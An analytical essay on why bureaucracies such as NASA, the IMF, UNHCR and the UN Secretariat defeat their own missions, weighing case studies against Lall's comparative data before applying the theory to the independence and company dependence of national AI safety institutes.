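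The *Columbia* accident strengthens the case for an organisational cause. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing, and all seven crew members died. NASA had seen foam debris for years, and engineers had come to regard it as acceptable too. After *Challenger*, NASA had transferred some of the managers responsible for the flawed decisions, and others had retired early. The pattern returned 17 years later under different people, so a few reckless individuals cannot fully explain it.

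However, Vaughan traces part of the cause to decisions outside NASA, where budget choices by Congress and the White House put an engineering culture under pressure to meet deadlines and save money. NASA's safety offices also drew their funds from the activities they oversaw. NASA is a national agency, and Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study that had looked for the mechanism in an international organisation. They did suggest that the UN refugee agency's growing tolerance of unsafe returns might be an example.

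A relaxed standard can also be a sign of learning, as when engineers loosen a limit because new tests show that it was too strict. The mechanism also doesn't explain cases where staff argued every exception afresh against the original limit, or where a manager knowingly accepted a serious risk to save time. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs each version of the standard and the reasons staff gave for each change.

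### Experts cut off from the results

Professional training teaches values as well as techniques. Doctors learn to put life first, soldiers learn to sacrifice it for a military objective, and economists learn to prize efficiency. When one profession dominates an organisation, its members can develop a shared view of the world that few outsiders hold. They may face no pressure to test that view if success is hard to measure and no competitor threatens to replace them. They start to overlook information that does not fit their categories, even when they need it for their work. Barnett and Finnemore call this mechanism "insulation".

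Barnett and Finnemore illustrate this with James Ferguson's study of the World Bank in Lesotho. Ferguson found that the Bank's description of the country bore little resemblance to what historians, geographers or demographers saw, but it presented exactly the problems that the Bank knew how to solve. He argued that the description was how the Bank's staff made Lesotho intelligible from their own point of view, not just bad scholarship. The projects they designed from it had a record of failure.

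Scholars, journalists and even the World Bank's own president at the time noticed that the Bank kept applying the same criteria despite a growing number of unsuccessful projects. Its staff showed little interest in finding out whether their projects worked. Jarat Chopra, who studied UN operations, observed a similar problem in the "lessons learned" conferences that followed the UN's intervention in Somalia. The organisers arranged them so that nothing damaging to the UN's record could come out. Officials also sometimes introduce new criteria after a project has failed so that they can present it as a success.

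Ferguson's comparison shows that the Bank's description of Lesotho was wrong and convenient, but not whether its economists believed it. They may have known better and written what would get a loan approved. In that case the cause would be material, because they would be protecting their lending business. Internal memos that described the country accurately would count against insulation as the explanation, as would a prompt change of method after the first projects failed.

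### Neutrality and relief in Bosnia

Barnett and Finnemore's remaining mechanism, "cultural contestation", begins with the division of labour. Each part of an organisation hires its own specialists and deals with different outsiders, so its staff develop their own idea of what the organisation is for. Leaders can settle a dispute between divisions by overruling one, but they then lose the expertise they set it up to provide. More often the dispute goes unsettled, and the organisation follows contradictory policies.

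In Bosnia the UN was committed both to helping people in need and to staying impartial, which many officials saw as the basis of its influence. Relief agency staff felt more strongly about the duty to help. Security Council resolutions allowed "all necessary means" to deliver aid and protect civilians in the safe areas, but the UN held back for fear that fighting one side would compromise its neutrality. Shashi Tharoor, a UN official who took part in these decisions, said it was hard to make war and peace with the same people at the same time.

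In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, one of the safe areas, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) examined the UN's own conduct. It was a report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping for most of the war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Takes Some Blame for ’95 Bosnia Massacre*, Annan blamed his own department for not allowing troops or NATO to use force against the Serbs. His admission deserves some weight because it went against his own interest, and it supports the view that the UN's internal culture was partly at fault.

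But the report also blamed the Security Council and member states. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the UN's investigators faulted the Council for not telling peacekeepers clearly when they could use force to protect civilians. If governments gave the UN incompatible tasks because they disagreed, its staff would have faced the contradiction even if they had been united.

Contestation would be the better explanation if relief and peacekeeping officials read the same instructions differently, and if those differences matched their training or division. If staff broadly agreed while governments quarrelled over the staff's orders, the Council would be the more likely source of the problem. If each division simply favoured whichever policy would bring it more money, Allison's bureaucratic politics would be enough to explain the dispute.

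### What makes pathology more likely

Barnett and Finnemore expect every bureaucracy to show some goal displacement, universalism and normalisation of deviance, because these problems come from its defining features. They argue that a vague mission, weak feedback and strong professionalism make these problems worse and can also produce insulation and contestation.

A vague mission gives staff no clear way to tell whether they have succeeded. An official whose task is to "promote development" may judge success by things that are easy to count, such as loans made or reports finished. Vagueness also lets each division claim that its own work is the real mission. Errors last longer when feedback is weak. A shop that misjudges its customers soon loses money, but a development agency may never hear from the villagers its project failed. Strong professionalism makes staff competent, but colleagues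 also tend to overlook the same things.

The shuttle accidents show that frequent feedback is not enough, and that staff also need to treat near misses as warnings. NASA learned after every flight whether the crew had returned safely, and engineers could inspect the damaged parts, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was harmless.

Weak feedback is also difficult to use as an explanation, because Barnett and Finnemore describe it as both a cause and a consequence of insulation. An investigator who infers weak feedback from an organisation's repeated mistakes cannot then use it to explain those mistakes. Investigators need to measure feedback separately, for example by checking whether outsiders evaluate the organisation's projects and whether staff change their plans afterwards.

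The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. Insulated staff are less likely to notice that a standard formula does not suit a particular country, and after using the formula many times, they may come to judge whether a project is well designed by whether it follows the formula.

Barnett and Finnemore call the link between the mechanisms and mission-defeating behaviour "probabilistic", meaning that they make failure more likely but not inevitable. Rules that prevent an official from helping an unusual applicant also prevent favouritism, and training that narrows people's vision also makes them good at their jobs. Which effect matters more depends on the circumstances.

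The claim about failure therefore needs the same kind of comparison as the claim about independence. If the theory is right, then among organisations with similar tasks and supervision, those with vague missions, weak feedback and a single dominant profession will defeat their own purposes more often. Barnett and Finnemore's examples cannot test this prediction, because they chose cases that critics already regarded as failures. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to study organisations that had the same features but did their jobs well.

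## How strong is the evidence from international organisations?

Barnett and Finnemore's fullest evidence comes from three case studies in *Rules for the World*, which cover the IMF's growing involvement in national economies, the UN refugee agency's turn towards sending refugees home, and the UN Secretariat's failure to recommend intervention in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide. In each case, a sceptic can argue that powerful states caused the outcome and the staff went along with it. Showing autonomy requires evidence against that explanation, and showing pathology also requires evidence linking the staff's choices to their organisation's culture.

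### The IMF's growing list of conditions

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Its 1944 founding articles did not provide for policy conditions on loans. Babb and Buira (2004), in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective*, traced how the conditions grew, using the letters in which borrowing governments set out their promises. Peru's first arrangement, in 1954, was two pages long and contained no explicit targets. The 1963 arrangement was six pages long and set limits on the budget and the money supply. By 1993 the arrangement had grown to thirteen pages, and Peru was promising privatisation, freer trade and looser labour laws.

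Promises like these are "structural" conditions, because they change a country's institutions and are hard to reverse. The average programme had 2 formal structural conditions in 1987, 16 in 1997 and 12 in 1999. Indonesia had 140 at the peak of the Asian financial crisis, counting looser policy commitments as well.

Barnett and Finnemore attribute this expansion to the staff's expertise. In the 1950s the Fund's economists developed a model in which excessive credit caused persistent payments deficits, and they used it to decide which targets to set. When programmes failed, the economists could have doubted their approach, but they concluded instead that they needed to influence more of the economy, and the Fund intervened more.

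Babb and Buira accept a bureaucratic explanation for the IMF's loan conditions in the 1950s. Lending had fallen to zero in 1950, and the young Fund found a role in setting standard budget and credit targets that were easy to measure and apply anywhere. Even then, the United States was blocking loans until the Fund adopted conditions. Babb and Buira mainly blame the US Treasury for the structural conditions of the 1980s and 1990s, and they call the process "mission push" instead of mission creep. In 1985 Treasury Secretary James Baker called on the Fund to help liberalise markets. Under a later secretary, Robert Rubin, the United States pressed the Fund to amend its articles so that it could require borrowers to lift capital controls.

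Some of the Fund's veterans objected to broadening its mandate. Joseph Gold, who had long directed its legal department, denied that it had jurisdiction over economic growth. Jacques Polak, the author of the 1950s model, opposed adding the promotion of capital flows to its purposes. The Fund later took on money laundering and terrorist financing. Its economists had little expertise in these subjects, so a theory about experts extending their own field does not explain the change well.

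But Babb and Buira describe their evidence as circumstantial, because the Fund's internal discussions were not open to the public. Buira also worked for the secretariat of the G24, a group of developing countries with a stake in the argument. One detail in their paper favours Barnett and Finnemore. During the 1980s the staff brought many proposals for structural conditions to the Fund's Executive Board, where representatives of developing countries at first resisted them fiercely. The staff seem to have acted on their own initiative, unless they were anticipating what the Treasury wanted.

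Discretion also shifted from the Board to the staff. In the late 1980s, arrangements averaged less than 0.5 "prior actions", steps that a government must take before it receives any money. By 1997–2000 the average was more than five, and the Board did not formally approve these actions.

Both accounts may be right about different borrowers. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* used the Fund's own records and found that American influence reduced the conditions on important countries that were vulnerable enough to ask for Washington's help. The Fund had broad authority in ordinary countries under ordinary circumstances. This is good evidence of autonomy, though a powerful member could suspend that autonomy when it cared enough. The evidence of pathology is weaker. Longer programmes followed failed ones, but this does not show whether the economists' training made them misread the failures.

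### Sending refugees home

UNHCR exists to protect refugees, and the central principle of refugee law is that nobody may force them back into danger. Before 1980 the agency saw return as one of three lasting solutions, along with settling in the country of first refuge and moving to a third country. In its discussions it insisted that any return be safe and voluntary. Barnett and Finnemore argue that it then lowered this standard in small steps. They cite its protection manuals and the resolutions of its governing committee, in which the standard became something to balance against other goals such as peacebuilding. In 1999 they had offered this case as their only example of normalised deviance, and they knew of no study of it in international organisations.

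One of the largest returns involved the Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Burma. More than 200,000 had gone back from Bangladesh by early 1996. Human Rights Watch's *The Rohingya Muslims* (1996) records that UNHCR called this a success and said it vindicated the agency's shift from relief to repatriation. Others doubted that the refugees had chosen to leave. A paper on UNHCR's website quotes Barnett's judgement that in this case, and in the return of Rwandans from Zaire and Tanzania, "voluntariness was pushed to its absolute limits, possibly beyond recognition".

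UNHCR's archives contain some direct evidence of staff attitudes. Humanitarian Practice Network's *'Primitive people'* quotes a senior official who told a 1993 meeting that the Rohingya "will go where they are told to go". The remark fits Barnett and Finnemore's claim that staff learned from the agency's categories to see refugees as powerless. It is better evidence of culture than anything in the IMF case, although a single remark can't explain a policy.

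States also had a large part in these returns. According to Refugee History's *We must not repeat the shameful history of returning Rohingya refugees*, Bangladesh and Burma agreed between themselves on the returns that followed the exoduses of 1978 and 1991. Bangladesh then drove people out with violence, military force and the withdrawal of food aid. The article calls UNHCR complicit. The agency could not have stopped an army, but it could have refused to take part, at the risk of leaving the refugees with no outside help.

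Forced Migration Review's *UNHCR and the ethics of repatriation* describes an interview with an official in Geneva who readily agreed that the agency no longer held to its original principles. The official said this was because states were demanding that refugees go home as quickly as possible, and because many countries emerging from war offered no objective benchmark of safety. The pressure from states supports the sceptic's reading. The lack of a benchmark, however, left staff to choose where to set the standard, and their culture could have influenced that choice.

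The timing also fits poorly with a gradual slide. Chimni's *From Resettlement to Involuntary Repatriation* dates the practical turn away from resettlement to about 1985, and notes that voluntary return had always been the preferred solution in principle. Resettlement depends on other governments offering places, so UNHCR could not have continued it alone. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, searched the agency's archives and found that UNHCR could not make returns safe and voluntary in either the 1970s or the 1990s, and that in some cases it was not willing to. If practice was already this poor in 1978, the strict standard of the years before 1980 existed mainly in written policy. The manuals may still have become more permissive, but the change would partly have brought them into line with what the agency already did.

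### Rwanda in 1994

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of a small UN force monitoring a peace agreement in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York that an informant had warned him of a plan to kill members of the Tutsi minority. He intended to seize hidden weapons, but headquarters forbade the raid. On 6 April unknown attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane, and the massacres began. The next day Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium soon withdrew its contingent.

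On 20 April Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali gave the Security Council three options: massive reinforcement, a cut to about 270 people, or complete withdrawal. He opposed complete withdrawal but did not recommend reinforcement, and the Council chose the cut. At the end of the month he asked the Council to reconsider. In May it authorised 5,500 troops, but most of them arrived after the genocide, which killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days.

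Barnett and Finnemore explain the Secretariat's silence in those first weeks by its peacekeeping culture. The peacekeeping rules required the same neutrality and restraint as in Bosnia, and the consent of the warring parties. Officials classed the killing as a renewed civil war, which the rules required them to stay out of. The deaths of American soldiers and UN peacekeepers in Somalia the year before had made them more attached to these rules. On this reading, the officials held back because they sincerely believed that restraint was the right course for the UN, not because they abandoned their principles out of fear or convenience.

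A sceptic would point out that a strong recommendation from the Secretariat would probably have failed, because the United States did not want another African intervention and Belgium was urging the UN to leave altogether. Barnett and Finnemore can accept this, because they are explaining why officials did not ask, not whether the Council would have agreed. But if officials stayed silent because they expected a refusal, they were responding to states. Only internal records can show whether that was the reason or whether they thought intervention improper. Notes showing that officials wanted reinforcements but dropped the idea as hopeless would support the sceptic. Barnett and Finnemore's account would be more convincing if nobody had raised the idea.

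The theory also explains peacekeeping failures of opposite kinds. In their 1999 article, Barnett and Finnemore cited observers who thought peacekeepers had behaved too aggressively in civil conflicts because they brought equipment and attitudes from wars between states. In Bosnia and Rwanda, critics complained that the UN used too little force. Both complaints could be true, since soldiers in the field and officials in New York have different training. But because the theory can attribute both failures to habit, it needs to predict which habit will prevail.

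### Do more independent organisations perform worse?

In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the Oxford political scientist Ranjit Lall set out to compare many organisations instead of studying a few failures. He grouped Barnett and Finnemore with economists who expect officials to pursue their own interests. Despite their differences, he argued, both imply that organisations with more autonomy will perform worse. Lall expected the opposite. He reasoned that states gain by committing themselves to a common goal before they create an organisation, but once it exists, each gains by bending it towards its national interests. The organisation therefore needs protection from its own members.

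Lall covered 53 organisations, most of them intergovernmental. Performance came from ratings that the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments had made between 2008 and 2013. Most of these ratings took in results, cost and management. Autonomy was an index of six items, each worth up to one point:

- whether the permanent staff propose policies
- whether they draft the budget
- whether they prepare the agenda of the governing body
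- whether that body decides by majority vote, so that no single state has a veto
- the share of contributions that comes from sources other than states
- the share of income that the organisation earns for itself

Lall gave every organisation two scores, one based on its formal rules and one on what happened in practice. The second drew on a survey of the organisations' heads and on their accounts. The two scores often differed, with a correlation of only 0.35.

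Organisations with more autonomy in practice tended to receive better ratings. The relationship was statistically significant in five of six analyses, and the exception used the Danish ratings, which covered only 17 organisations. In the analysis that averaged all five governments' ratings, an extra point of autonomy was associated with a performance rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Together with an organisation's age, staff numbers and field presence, autonomy in practice accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in ratings. When Lall used formal autonomy instead, the figure fell to about 3 per cent, and the relationship was not significant in any of the six analyses.

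Two UN food agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), show how Lall thinks this works. Both promote food security, include almost every state, and had about 4,000 full-time staff. Their formal rules also give officials considerable freedom.

| | **FAO** | **WFP** |
|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes the main plans in practice?** | Committees of state delegates | The agency's own officials |
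| **How does the governing body decide?** | Almost always by consensus, whatever the rules require | Usually by consensus, but often by majority on sensitive matters |
| **Rank among 50 bodies that Britain and Australia rated** | Fifth from the bottom | Eighth from the top |

Western food exporters blocked the FAO's plan for a world food reserve in the 1940s because they feared it would lower prices. But during the Cold War, WFP officials pushed through projects in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal American opposition.

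*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) extends the analysis to 54 institutions between 2008 and 2018 and adds more matched cases. It also ranks the institutions by their average rating from donor governments. The World Bank, which Barnett and Finnemore used as an example of experts cut off from results, ranks first. The IMF is 19th and UNHCR 22nd, both in the upper half.

These rankings do not refute the case studies, which mostly concern earlier events. Some of the governments that gave the ratings are major shareholders of the World Bank and may rate it well because it suits them. However, Lall found that the donors' ratings broadly matched surveys that included governments and other groups in developing countries. If bureaucratic culture regularly ruined these organisations, their later records would probably look worse.

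### What the ratings leave open

States may give more independence to organisations that already perform well, in which case the correlation would not show that independence helps. Lall tried to address this by using the technical complexity of an organisation's work, which makes staff harder to supervise and so should raise autonomy. If complexity affects performance in no other way, any link between the two must run through autonomy. The results held up, but Lall advised caution because nobody can verify that assumption. An agency full of specialists, for example, may perform better because of their expertise rather than its autonomy. By 2023 Lall was arguing that autonomy improves performance, which then protects autonomy.

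One of Lall's measures of complexity was the share of senior managers with a graduate qualification in the organisation's field. This is close to what Barnett and Finnemore call strong professionalism, which they expected to make pathology worse. Lall's results imply that organisations with a higher share of these managers tended to get better ratings. Professional training might still narrow people's vision, but any harm from this seems to have been smaller than the benefit of competence, or of the independence that came with it.

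However, Lall's index doesn't measure culture, such as whether staff treat rules as ends in themselves or learn from failed projects. Bauer and Ege (2016), in *Bureaucratic autonomy of international organizations' secretariats*, distinguish autonomy of will, a secretariat's capacity to form its own preferences, from autonomy of action, its capacity to act on them. They estimate both from structural features such as staffing and resources. Lall's six items mostly concern action, while Barnett and Finnemore's argument is mainly about will, particularly how staff come to want something that harms the mission. An organisation could score highly on Lall's index whether or not its culture was healthy.

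The two food agencies also differ in how clear their tasks are and how much feedback they get, and both should matter under Barnett and Finnemore's theory. The WFP can count the people it feeds and quickly learns when a convoy has not arrived. The FAO collects statistics, gives advice and drafts voluntary guidelines, and it may never find out whether these reduced hunger. These differences could explain some of the gap in ratings. Lall would answer that the FAO does this kind of work because states would not let it do more. To judge between these explanations, a researcher would need two agencies with equally measurable tasks but different degrees of independence.

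Average ratings can also hide rare disasters. An organisation that runs nine operations well and stands aside during a genocide in the tenth might still get a respectable score. Lall's findings count strongly against the view that independence usually makes organisations worse, but they are much weaker evidence on whether culture causes occasional grave failures, which is the issue in the Rwandan case.

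### Can states correct an organisation that has strayed?

If an organisation's culture causes its failures, new instructions from states should have a limited effect. The World Bank offers a test, because environmental groups and several governments spent years pressing it to stop financing destructive projects. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, examined its institutional reforms and lending between 1980 and 2000. They used a principal-agent model with two complications. The Bank's many principals have to agree before they can give it clear orders, and those orders can lose force at every stage of a long chain from voters to governments to the Bank's board to its managers and staff.

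Their model explains how the Bank could depart from its members' wishes, and how member states could bring it back with the usual tools of screening, monitoring and tighter contracts. On this view, drift is a problem of supervision, and better supervision should fix it.

Gutner's *World Bank Environmental Reform* (2005) agreed that principal-agent theory was promising but questioned whether this model was new, and criticised its methods and data. Gutner also observed that most international organisations have widely recognised gaps between their mandates and their performance, which the major theories do not explain well. Nielson and Tierney defended their work in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005) and proposed ways to answer Gutner's questions.

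Lending figures are a limited guide to culture. A bank can approve more loans for forests and clean water while its engineers design dams as they always have. A change in the portfolio shows that states can influence what staff do, but not whether the staff have changed their minds or whether the new projects work. If the staff's habits survived the reforms, Barnett and Finnemore would expect the environmental loans to follow the Bank's usual formulas. Researchers could check this by comparing project documents from before and after each reform.

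### The case for studying failures

A study of failures alone cannot show which features caused them. For example, rigid rules would not by themselves explain why ten missions failed if ninety others with equally rigid rules succeeded. Lall makes a similar objection to *Rules for the World*, whose three cases are "rich and suggestive" but "exhibit minimal variation in autonomy or performance". Lall adds that the theory does not explain why only some organisations acquire enough autonomy to go wrong, or why states would keep delegating to bodies that are bound to disappoint them.

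That last complaint overstates the theory, since Barnett and Finnemore called the link between bureaucracy and failure probabilistic. But a claim about probability needs a count of successes, which their book does not provide. Later work in their tradition has the same limitation. Zomerhuis's observations at a UN office in Brussels supported the claim that such bodies have real autonomy, but Zomerhuis selected the office because it seemed an extreme example of a bureaucratic and autonomous organisation. Studying an extreme case is a sensible way to refine a concept, but it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

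Constructivists, who study how shared ideas and rules shape what people want, can reply that the cases are meant to show how organisations go wrong, not how often they do. Only memos, minutes and interviews can show whether an official thought a refugee's consent mattered; donor ratings don't record it. The three cases are also hard tests for a theory of autonomy. UNHCR depends largely on voluntary contributions from governments, and war is the subject on which states should be least willing to defer to an international secretariat. If officials could shape decisions there, they probably can in many less contentious fields.

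Constructivists can also reply to the sceptic that what states want depends partly on what officials tell them. In April 1994 several members of the Security Council had few sources of their own on Rwanda, so they relied on the Secretariat, which described the violence as a civil war. Agreement between staff and states therefore does not show that the states were in charge. This reply is weaker for the United States and France, which had their own information and were among the members whose troops and money mattered most. The theory also becomes impossible to refute if disagreement counts as evidence of the staff's autonomy and agreement as evidence of their influence, so researchers still have to trace who first proposed a policy.

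Comparing decisions by the same organisation would also help. In November 1992 Boutros-Ghali favoured using force to protect food deliveries in Somalia, a few days after the United States had offered to lead the operation. Seventeen months later no major power offered to lead an operation in Rwanda, and he did not recommend reinforcement. This suggests that the Secretariat asked for what powerful states were ready to supply. Barnett and Finnemore would answer that the disaster in Somalia had changed the Secretariat's culture. A later crisis in which a major power offered troops before the Secretariat made its recommendation could help distinguish between these explanations. If officials still advised against force, culture would be the better explanation.

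## Do AI safety institutes have the independence the theory assumes?

AI safety institutes employ the kind of expert staff Barnett and Finnemore described, but politicians can control them far more easily than states can control the IMF or UNHCR. The institutes are only a few years old, and the first ones were national bodies set up without legislation of their own. They depend on AI companies for the models they test.

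Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that most scholarship on the subject described AI rules or gave policy advice. They proposed using theories of international relations to explain where the rules come from. Their agenda covers rules made above the state, so studying an institute inside a national government also requires theories about domestic agencies.

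The table compares the American and British institutes with the EU's AI Office and Japan's institute. The American and British budgets are 2026 figures from ABC News, which put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The American staff number and the European and Japanese funding entries come from the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues.

| | **US institute** | **UK institute** | **EU AI Office** | **Japan's institute** |
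|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | No statute; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 | No statute; part of the Cabinet Office | Part of the European Commission, with duties under the EU's AI Act | Set up in February 2024 under a government science council |
| **Who can change the mission?** | The Commerce Department and the White House | The prime minister and the AI minister | EU lawmakers for duties in the Act; the Commission for internal organisation | The Japanese government |
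| **Money and staff** | $10 million a year; about a dozen staff in 2024 | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | €46.5 million to set up | Funding unclear in 2024 |
| **Formal powers** | None | None | Information requests, model evaluations and fines, through the Commission | None |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, often before release | Can be compulsory | Voluntary |

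The AI Office comes closest in structure to the organisations in the theory, such as the IMF, because it serves many states, belongs to a permanent civil service, and has duties set out in law. But it is not a typical safety institute. Araujo and colleagues treat it as a different kind of body from the first institutes because it regulates the whole European AI market.

### Where the theory fits

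Weber's account of bureaucracy does not require a body to have member states. Merton's naturalisation officials and the NASA engineers in Vaughan's study worked for national agencies. The naturalisation officials did not have much independence from Congress, but nobody above them was watching each case. An institute could develop pathologies in the same way, even with little power to choose its own mission.

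The institutes' clearest bureaucratic trait is expertise. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given as Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026) credited the UK institute with more than a hundred technical experts. A minister cannot repeat their tests to check the results. The institute also has influence abroad through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes use it, including the American one. No treaty or law requires them to. In the terms of *Rules for the World*, the UK institute is "an authority" on AI testing, though it is not "in authority" over anyone.

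Continuity is much weaker. The UK body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tells potential recruits that its structure lets it "operate like a startup". People who join from a company and expect to return to one have less reason to grow attached to procedures than Merton's officials, who expected to stay until they drew their pensions. A young institute may therefore be less likely to treat rules as ends in themselves. However, quick turnover also helps exceptions become normal, and staff may be more likely to forget the reasons for the rules.

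The conditions that Barnett and Finnemore thought made pathology more likely are plausibly present here too. No particular amount of scientific understanding would complete the UK institute's mission. Its technical staff come from a small field, and the senior ones include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Institutes get better feedback on cyber testing than on biological testing. A team that reports a software flaw soon learns whether it was right, because engineers can look for the flaw and fix it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. But if an institute concludes that a model would help someone make a pathogen, and nobody tries, the institute learns almost nothing about whether its test was any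 good. The theory would therefore predict that mistaken methods last longer in biological testing than in cyber testing, even within the same institute. If researchers found the reverse, weak feedback would be a poor explanation of failure.

### One minister instead of many states

Disagreement among members gives an international organisation much of its freedom. Suppose three states jointly run a testing body. One wants 20 per cent of its budget to go to cyber tests, another 50 and the third 80. The staff have set the share at 70. If all three states must agree on any change, the share will stay at 70, because the state that wants 80 would oppose a cut and the other two would oppose an increase. The same would be true of any share the staff chose between 20 and 80 per cent.

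A single minister who wanted 50 per cent could order the staff back to 50 immediately on noticing the change. Majority voting would also remove most of the staff's protection, since two of the three states prefer 50 to 70.

The veto helps the staff only if they can act without asking first. If they needed unanimous permission to set the share, the same disagreement would stop them from setting it. Lall could reasonably count majority voting as a source of autonomy because it helps the staff get their proposals through. But it also makes it easier for states to correct the staff afterwards. Which effect matters more depends on how much the staff can do without a vote.

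The UK institute is close to the case of the single minister. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office in a reorganisation that also merged its old parent department with the business and trade department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported. The IMF's members could not rearrange the Fund so quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help build Britain's private AI-testing industry, but they accept that this would require a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate. They do not suggest that its staff could take on the work on their own initiative, as UNRWA's staff did when they opened an office in Brussels.

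However, ministers have little time and depend on the institute's experts for advice about the subject they work on. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, so the prime minister's advice on AI risk comes partly from one of the institute's leaders. This could give the institute more influence over its instructions. It could also tighten political control, because Leung will hear early what the prime minister wants. The taskforce's minutes would show whether proposals come mostly from the institute or from ministers.

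The American institute has several overseers. Congress sets its budget, and the commerce secretary runs the department that houses it. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the institute. An international organisation also has many principals, but the states on its board often have to agree before they can give an order. The American overseers can each act alone, so every additional one is another person who can redirect the staff. In the example of the cyber tests, this would be like letting each of the three states reset the share without consulting the others.

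Having several overseers can still help an institute if one objects to what another is doing. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Staff who wanted to publish would have had allies in Congress, though a question from Congress is much weaker than an order from the department.

If the staff of a national institute drift from their mandate, they are therefore most likely to do so in decisions a minister cannot easily see, such as which tests to run first or what result counts as alarming. They have much less room to rewrite the mission. In Bauer and Ege's terms, they may have autonomy of will but little autonomy of action.

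### Can an institute earn its independence?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that agencies can win freedom that no law gives them. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) compares three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture showed they could do things nobody else could, and won the trust of many different groups, from farmers to moral reformers. Refusing them then became politically damaging. The Interior Department never built such a reputation and stayed under closer control.

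The UK institute has some of what Carpenter's successful departments had. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting leading technical talent at lower salaries than the private sector pays, and count similar bodies in ten other countries. In November 2026 a cross-party group of MPs called its work "invaluable" in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). But the institute is only three years old, and its supporters are mostly people who already work on AI, a much narrower following than that of a department that delivered letters to every farm. It also faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, which makes it harder to claim that it can do work no one else can.

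An episode in autumn 2026 partly tests whether the institutes have this independence. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported in September that the American government had asked the two companies to withhold models from British testers because it wanted to make sure the companies' systems were secure before they shared them with partners. The government dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

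Carpenter's theory would attribute the quick recovery to the institute's reputation, which made the British hard to exclude. Ordinary diplomacy between allies could explain it just as well, and the Cabinet Office credited the new round of tests to work with both the developers and the American government. Carpenter's theory also concerns how agencies resist their own politicians, whereas this pressure came from a foreign government. Better evidence for the theory would be a case in which British ministers wanted to stop a line of testing but backed down because of who would complain.

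### Did anyone make the institutes weak on purpose?

Terry Moe, another political scientist, was more pessimistic about how agencies begin. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Moe argued that an agency's opponents usually have enough votes to bargain over its design, and use them to make it work badly. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, business groups wanted a weak agency. The final law gave research to a separate institute in a different department, and appeals to a separate commission. Moe added that an agency's supporters can also damage it, because they fear losing a later election and so bind it with detailed rules that no successor can easily change.

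The institutes' lack of powers looks at first like the work of opponents. The American bill also has features relevant to Moe's argument. Roll Call reported that it would authorise $20 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2032 and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the money insufficient. He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the hiring cap, but withdrew both proposals.

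But the committee approved the bill unanimously, and its chairman, Brian Babin, supported raising the funding. Obernolte said it was not yet possible to know how much the institute needed. The politicians had postponed a dispute over money, and their statements are weak evidence of sabotage. To confirm Moe's explanation, a researcher would need drafts or lobbying records showing who asked for the cap and why.

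The founding of the institutes fits Moe's theory less well. Governments announced them in 2023 and 2024 without passing laws, so opponents in the legislature had little chance to bargain over their structure. Supporters did not bind them with detailed rules either, so later governments could change them easily. Haste and a wish for companies' voluntary cooperation may explain the institutes' lack of powers better than opponents' hostility does.

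Britain considered giving its institute a firmer legal basis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a planned bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers. In November 2026 the Commons committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Moe would have a strong case if companies or a foreign government persuaded ministers to drop the plan, but not if ministers simply ran out of parliamentary time.

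### Dependence on the companies

An AI institute without legal powers has no equivalent to IMF economists' power to suspend a loan when a government refuses to open its books. The Commons committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access to new models, disclose incidents, or act when their own assessment of a model differs from the public one.

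Companies also have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from specialists, some of whom have access to classified information that the companies lack, and a favourable result may reassure customers. But the institute is still more dependent on the company, because it needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release, and the company can release the model without that testing.

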